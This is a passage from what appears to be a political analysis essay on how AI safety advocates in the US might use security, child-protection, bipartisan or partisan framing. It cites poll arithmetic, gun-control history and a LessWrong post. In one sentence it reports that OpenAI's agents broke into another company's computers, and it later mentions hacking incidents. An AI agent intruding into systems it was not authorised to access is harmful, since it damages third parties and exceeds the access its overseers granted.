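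### Calling safety "security"

Supporters of the security argument can point to votes and federal action as well as a new name. The argument won Republican votes for chip export rules. In his June 2026 order on testing, published by the White House, Trump justified federal action by citing "new national security considerations". Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the Director of National Intelligence leads the task force that set the auditor deadline, and that Vance, who in Paris had mocked worries about safety, is a member.

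Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, doubts that advocates can get the same result by changing their vocabulary. He imagines a head of "AI security" who goes to Congress to argue for limits on open models and warn about loss of control. Legislators would soon notice that the head of "AI safety" has been making the same argument for years. They would ask what the difference is, and he couldn't admit that he uses "security" because it sounds better to Republicans.

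Leicht's objection is convincing when only the words change. Kyle could answer it better because he had ruled out work on bias and added a team to study crime. Advocates can also honestly present some of their longstanding concerns as security problems. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into another company's computers, which advocates can fairly call a security failure. A biased hiring tool is harder to describe that way, as is a gradual transfer of decisions to machines that nobody is using as a weapon.

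The security argument also has drawbacks. Officials who treat testing as a security matter tend to keep it secret, and CBS News reported in September that the White House hadn't released its testing framework. People who oppose limits on AI can also make security arguments, such as that falling behind China is the greater danger. Both sides did this in the debate over nuclear testing. Scientists who wanted to stop the tests in the 1950s and early 1960s found that they had to argue as supporters of a strong deterrent, while Edward Teller, a physicist with equally good credentials, told senators that a test ban would endanger the country. The Senate ratified the 1963 treaty anyway, but the treaty allowed underground testing to continue.

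### Child protection, and how to test either argument

Child protection has an even wider appeal. Officials in both parties have sued AI companies over harm to children, and Trump asked for a federal law that would override state AI laws except those protecting children. But that concession also shows the argument's limits, because a legislator can vote to protect children and still remove every other safeguard. Parental controls would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

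Few experiments, if any, seem to have tested these arguments on Democrats and Republicans separately. Lundgren and Tallberg compared rules aimed at safety with rules aimed at innovation, which is a different question. A better test would describe the same rule on outside testing to everyone, but randomly vary whether it is presented as a safety, security or child protection measure.

Such a test needs a large sample. Suppose about 70% of each group support the rule, and the researchers want to know whether the "security" description raises support more among Republicans than among Democrats. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the parties in that effect, they would need about 2,600 people in each of six groups (three descriptions for each party), or nearly 16,000 in all. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 4,000 in all, so a poll of 1,000 people could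 miss either one.

The security argument may be better aimed at politicians than at voters. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of voters in each party supported mandatory "safety tests", so there was no partisan gap for a new description to close. Politicians worry about donors, primary elections and the president as well as polls, so even a large survey of voters couldn't show how a Republican senator would respond.

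### The case for avoiding party ties

Some advocates want to keep AI safety from belonging to either party. They draw on the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who describe how a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups can handle an issue for years, discussing it in technical terms and changing policy in small steps. A disaster, a new moral argument or a popular movement can then move the issue into general party politics, where policy changes suddenly and for ideological reasons.

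If that happens to AI, one party may make opposition to safeguards part of its identity, and it can remove them when it eventually wins an election. Powerful models will need testing whoever is president, so advocates conclude that moderate support from both parties is worth more than full support from one. They favour having a wide range of people present the case, giving both parties the same briefings, and staying neutral towards AI ethics campaigners, whom many conservatives see as left-wing. The same reasoning supports looking for the least partisan policy area, as legislators did in Idaho and Colorado.

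Their main cautionary example is gun control. Until 1977 the National Rifle Association focused mostly on hunting, marksmanship and conservation, and officials generally discussed gun laws as a way to prevent crime. At that year's convention, members who wanted to fight gun laws voted out the leadership. The association turned to defending the right to bear arms, and guns became a matter of party identity. States have since moved in opposite directions, with some letting people carry guns without a permit and others letting courts take guns from people judged dangerous.

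The comparison is weaker than it looks. Opponents of gun control took over the NRA at its Cincinnati convention, so supporters of gun control couldn't have prevented the change by staying neutral. AI safety advocates similarly can't control what Sacks says about them or what Republicans write about them in the party platform. The partisan split over guns also took much longer than one convention. In 1994 the House passed a ban on assault weapons by 216 votes to 214, with 38 Republicans in favour and 77 Democrats against. Even now, people in both parties broadly support some limits, such as keeping guns from those under domestic violence restraining orders.

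The case for neutrality would be weaker if laws passed by one party regularly survived when the other took power. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 without a single Republican vote, and a Republican Congress under Trump failed to repeal it in 2017. But millions of people stood to lose health insurance, while few voters would notice if an AI laboratory stopped testing its models for bioweapons risks. The case would also be weaker if quiet, technical safeguards were drawn into party fights anyway. This happened to the hepatitis B vaccine, although it had stayed out of those fights for three decades.

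### The case for accepting partisan help

*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), a November post on LessWrong, takes the opposite view. It starts from the premise that strict regulation of AI companies is now popular and that people care about it. Under those conditions, garrison argues, politicians who adopt the cause improve their own image without damaging the cause's, while their opponents are hurt politically by resisting it.

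The post gives several examples. Trump retreated on tariffs and on what garrison calls the "Minneapolis occupation" after intense partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular. Republican attacks on Joe Biden's border policy didn't push him to loosen it. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, many right-wing users reposted his message, saying they disliked him but agreed.

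garrison also argues that Trump, who will probably be president for two more years, may be the only person who could bring about a pause in frontier development. Trump won't readily do something he expects to hurt the stock market, so advocates need to make the issue much more prominent. Many of the largest audiences follow partisans, so garrison wants money and support to go to groups on both sides. garrison expects most groups to accept it even if the donor also funds their opponents, as corporations do, though they might refuse it from a donor as famously partisan as George Soros.

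The tariff example may support the opposite conclusion. If Trump retreated partly because markets fell, fear of the market pushed him towards what his critics wanted, but the same fear would push him away from a pause on AI. His policies on tariffs and in Minneapolis were also ones he had started and could stop, whereas a pause would require him to impose something new. The people who reposted Sanders chose to, so their reposts don't show how many others turned against the idea because of him.

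In 2013, the Senate blocked a proposal to require background checks on more gun sales, even though roughly nine in ten Americans supported the idea. A gunman had killed 20 children at a Connecticut school a few months earlier, and Barack Obama campaigned for the proposal, a compromise written by a Democratic and a Republican senator. It won 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. Opponents were more likely than supporters to choose candidates based on the issue.

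Polls in 2027 could test the argument, once Democratic committees begin promoting AI bills. If Republican support for testing stays near 72%, garrison will have been right about the main danger. If it falls to around half while Trump's position stays the same, that would be strong evidence against the post.

### When partisan help is worth its cost

The disagreement is partly about arithmetic. A Republican senator feels pressure from Republican voters who would change their vote over AI. Suppose 5% of Republican voters would, and 72% of that group support a testing rule while 28% oppose it. The net pressure in favour is 5% × (72 − 28), or 2.2 points. A Democratic campaign might triple the size of the group but reduce its support for the rule.

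| Invented example, Republican voters | Before the campaign | Support falls to 60% | Support falls to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would change their vote over AI | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Supporters minus opponents in that group | 44 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| Net pressure for the rule | 2.2 points | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |

In this example, the campaign helps as long as support stays above about 57%. It would have less room for error if opponents cared more than supporters, as they did with guns. Partisan help is therefore most useful when a measure starts with a large majority and its supporters feel strongly about it. It is riskier for an obscure measure that few people would vote on.

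Earlier cases partly fit this pattern. Republicans turned away from climate science as Democrats took up the cause, at a time when few Republicans considered climate change urgent. Trump signed his accord with AI companies when the issue was prominent, although the hacking incidents may have influenced him more than criticism did. The midterm results can't show whether the pattern holds, because a Democratic wave explains nearly all of them.

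The defeat of the ban on state AI laws in 2025 supports part of each argument. Bannon, Hawley and 17 Republican governors helped to stop it alongside Democrats. Nearly all of them were committed partisans with their own reasons and audiences. Such a coalition is close to what garrison recommends, and it also kept either party from claiming the result as its own. Advocates would miss allies like these if they avoided party ties altogether, and would struggle to recruit them if they funded mostly one side.

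How much one party can do alone also depends on which offices it holds. From January 2027 Democrats will control Congress, but Trump can veto their bills, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. Without Republican help they could hold hearings and make it politically damaging for him to refuse, but to pass a law they would need either his signature or a large number of Republican votes. Democrats in California can pass a safety law alone, but they may still need Republicans in Congress to help block a federal law that would override it.
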